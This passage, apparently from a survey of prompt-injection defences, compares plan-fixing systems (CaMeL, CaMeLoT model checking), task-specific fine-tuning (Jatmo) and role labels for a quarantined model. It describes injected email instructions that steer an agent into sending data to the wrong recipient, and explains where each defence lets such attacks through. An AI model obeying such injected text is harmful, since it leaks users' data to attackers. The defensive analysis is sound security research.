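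Nikolaou and colleagues address another problem with fixing a plan in advance: the agent may do most of the work before a forbidden step is detected. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts CaMeL's program into a finite set of states, and a model checker examines every path through those states before any tool runs. One possible rule is that the agent must never send a message to an untrusted recipient. The program for Bob's request breaks this rule because the address comes from the quarantined model.

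The checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model can use that path to write a new program, such as one that takes Bob's address from the user's contacts. Because no tool has run, this feedback contains nothing from the email, unlike the error messages in CaMeL's own retry loop. The checker considers paths through loops that could never occur, so it may reject a safe program.

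None of these methods removes the conflict in tasks like making whatever payment a file specifies, because the user has given the file's author control over the payment. A developer can limit the amount or ask the user to confirm the recipient, but has to know in advance which limits are reasonable.

### Models trained for one task

Jatmo, by Piet and colleagues (2024), instead removes the instruction channel from the model's input. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes how a developer fine-tunes a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions, on a single task. If the task is summarising emails, the model receives only the email and writes a summary. Fine-tuning has put the developer's instruction into the weights, so no part of the input needs to take precedence over another.

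The model is predicted to resist injections because it never learned in training to carry out arbitrary instructions. But it still uses learned weights to compute its output from the email, and its pretraining text probably included many requests followed by answers. With different weights, the same architecture could follow every command in its input.

Removing the instruction channel therefore does not give noninterference for any part of the output. An application that only displays the summary limits an injection to producing a misleading one. But if another program reads function calls from the model's output, the email can affect those calls. A developer also needs a separately trained model for each task, which rules out an assistant that accepts new requests from its users.

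### Role labels for the quarantined model

In CaMeL or FIDES, the planner writes new questions for the quarantined model during use, so the model receives a trusted question and untrusted text together. Role embeddings and attention gates address this situation. The software limits what the quarantined model can do, and a role label could make the model less likely to return a value specified in an injected instruction.

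This matters most when the policy would allow the false value. If Bob's email contains an instruction to answer with Carol's address, and Carol is allowed to read the file, the check before sending will not stop the call. The attack then succeeds as often as the quarantined model follows the instruction. Lowering that rate from 50 to 5 per cent would prevent nine out of ten such errors, though the model could still follow the instruction in the next email.

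Using these designs in a quarantined model also avoids some of their weaknesses. ASIDE largely lost the ability to call tools in tests by Shilov and colleagues, but a quarantined model doesn't need that ability because it has no tools. Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign followed far fewer of the user's instructions after untrusted text had appeared in a conversation, while the version with attention gates remained stable. An application can start a new conversation with the quarantined model for every question, which should make this problem less important.

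The planner and the quarantined model can also be different. Costa and colleagues used the same model for both jobs, as did Kolluri and colleagues, but a developer could keep a closed frontier model as the planner and add role labels to an open-weight model that reads the data. None of the work discussed here tests this combination. ASIDE confused property developers with property taxes, which is a reason to measure how accurately such a model extracts information, since a wrong address does the same harm whether it comes from an attack or a misreading.
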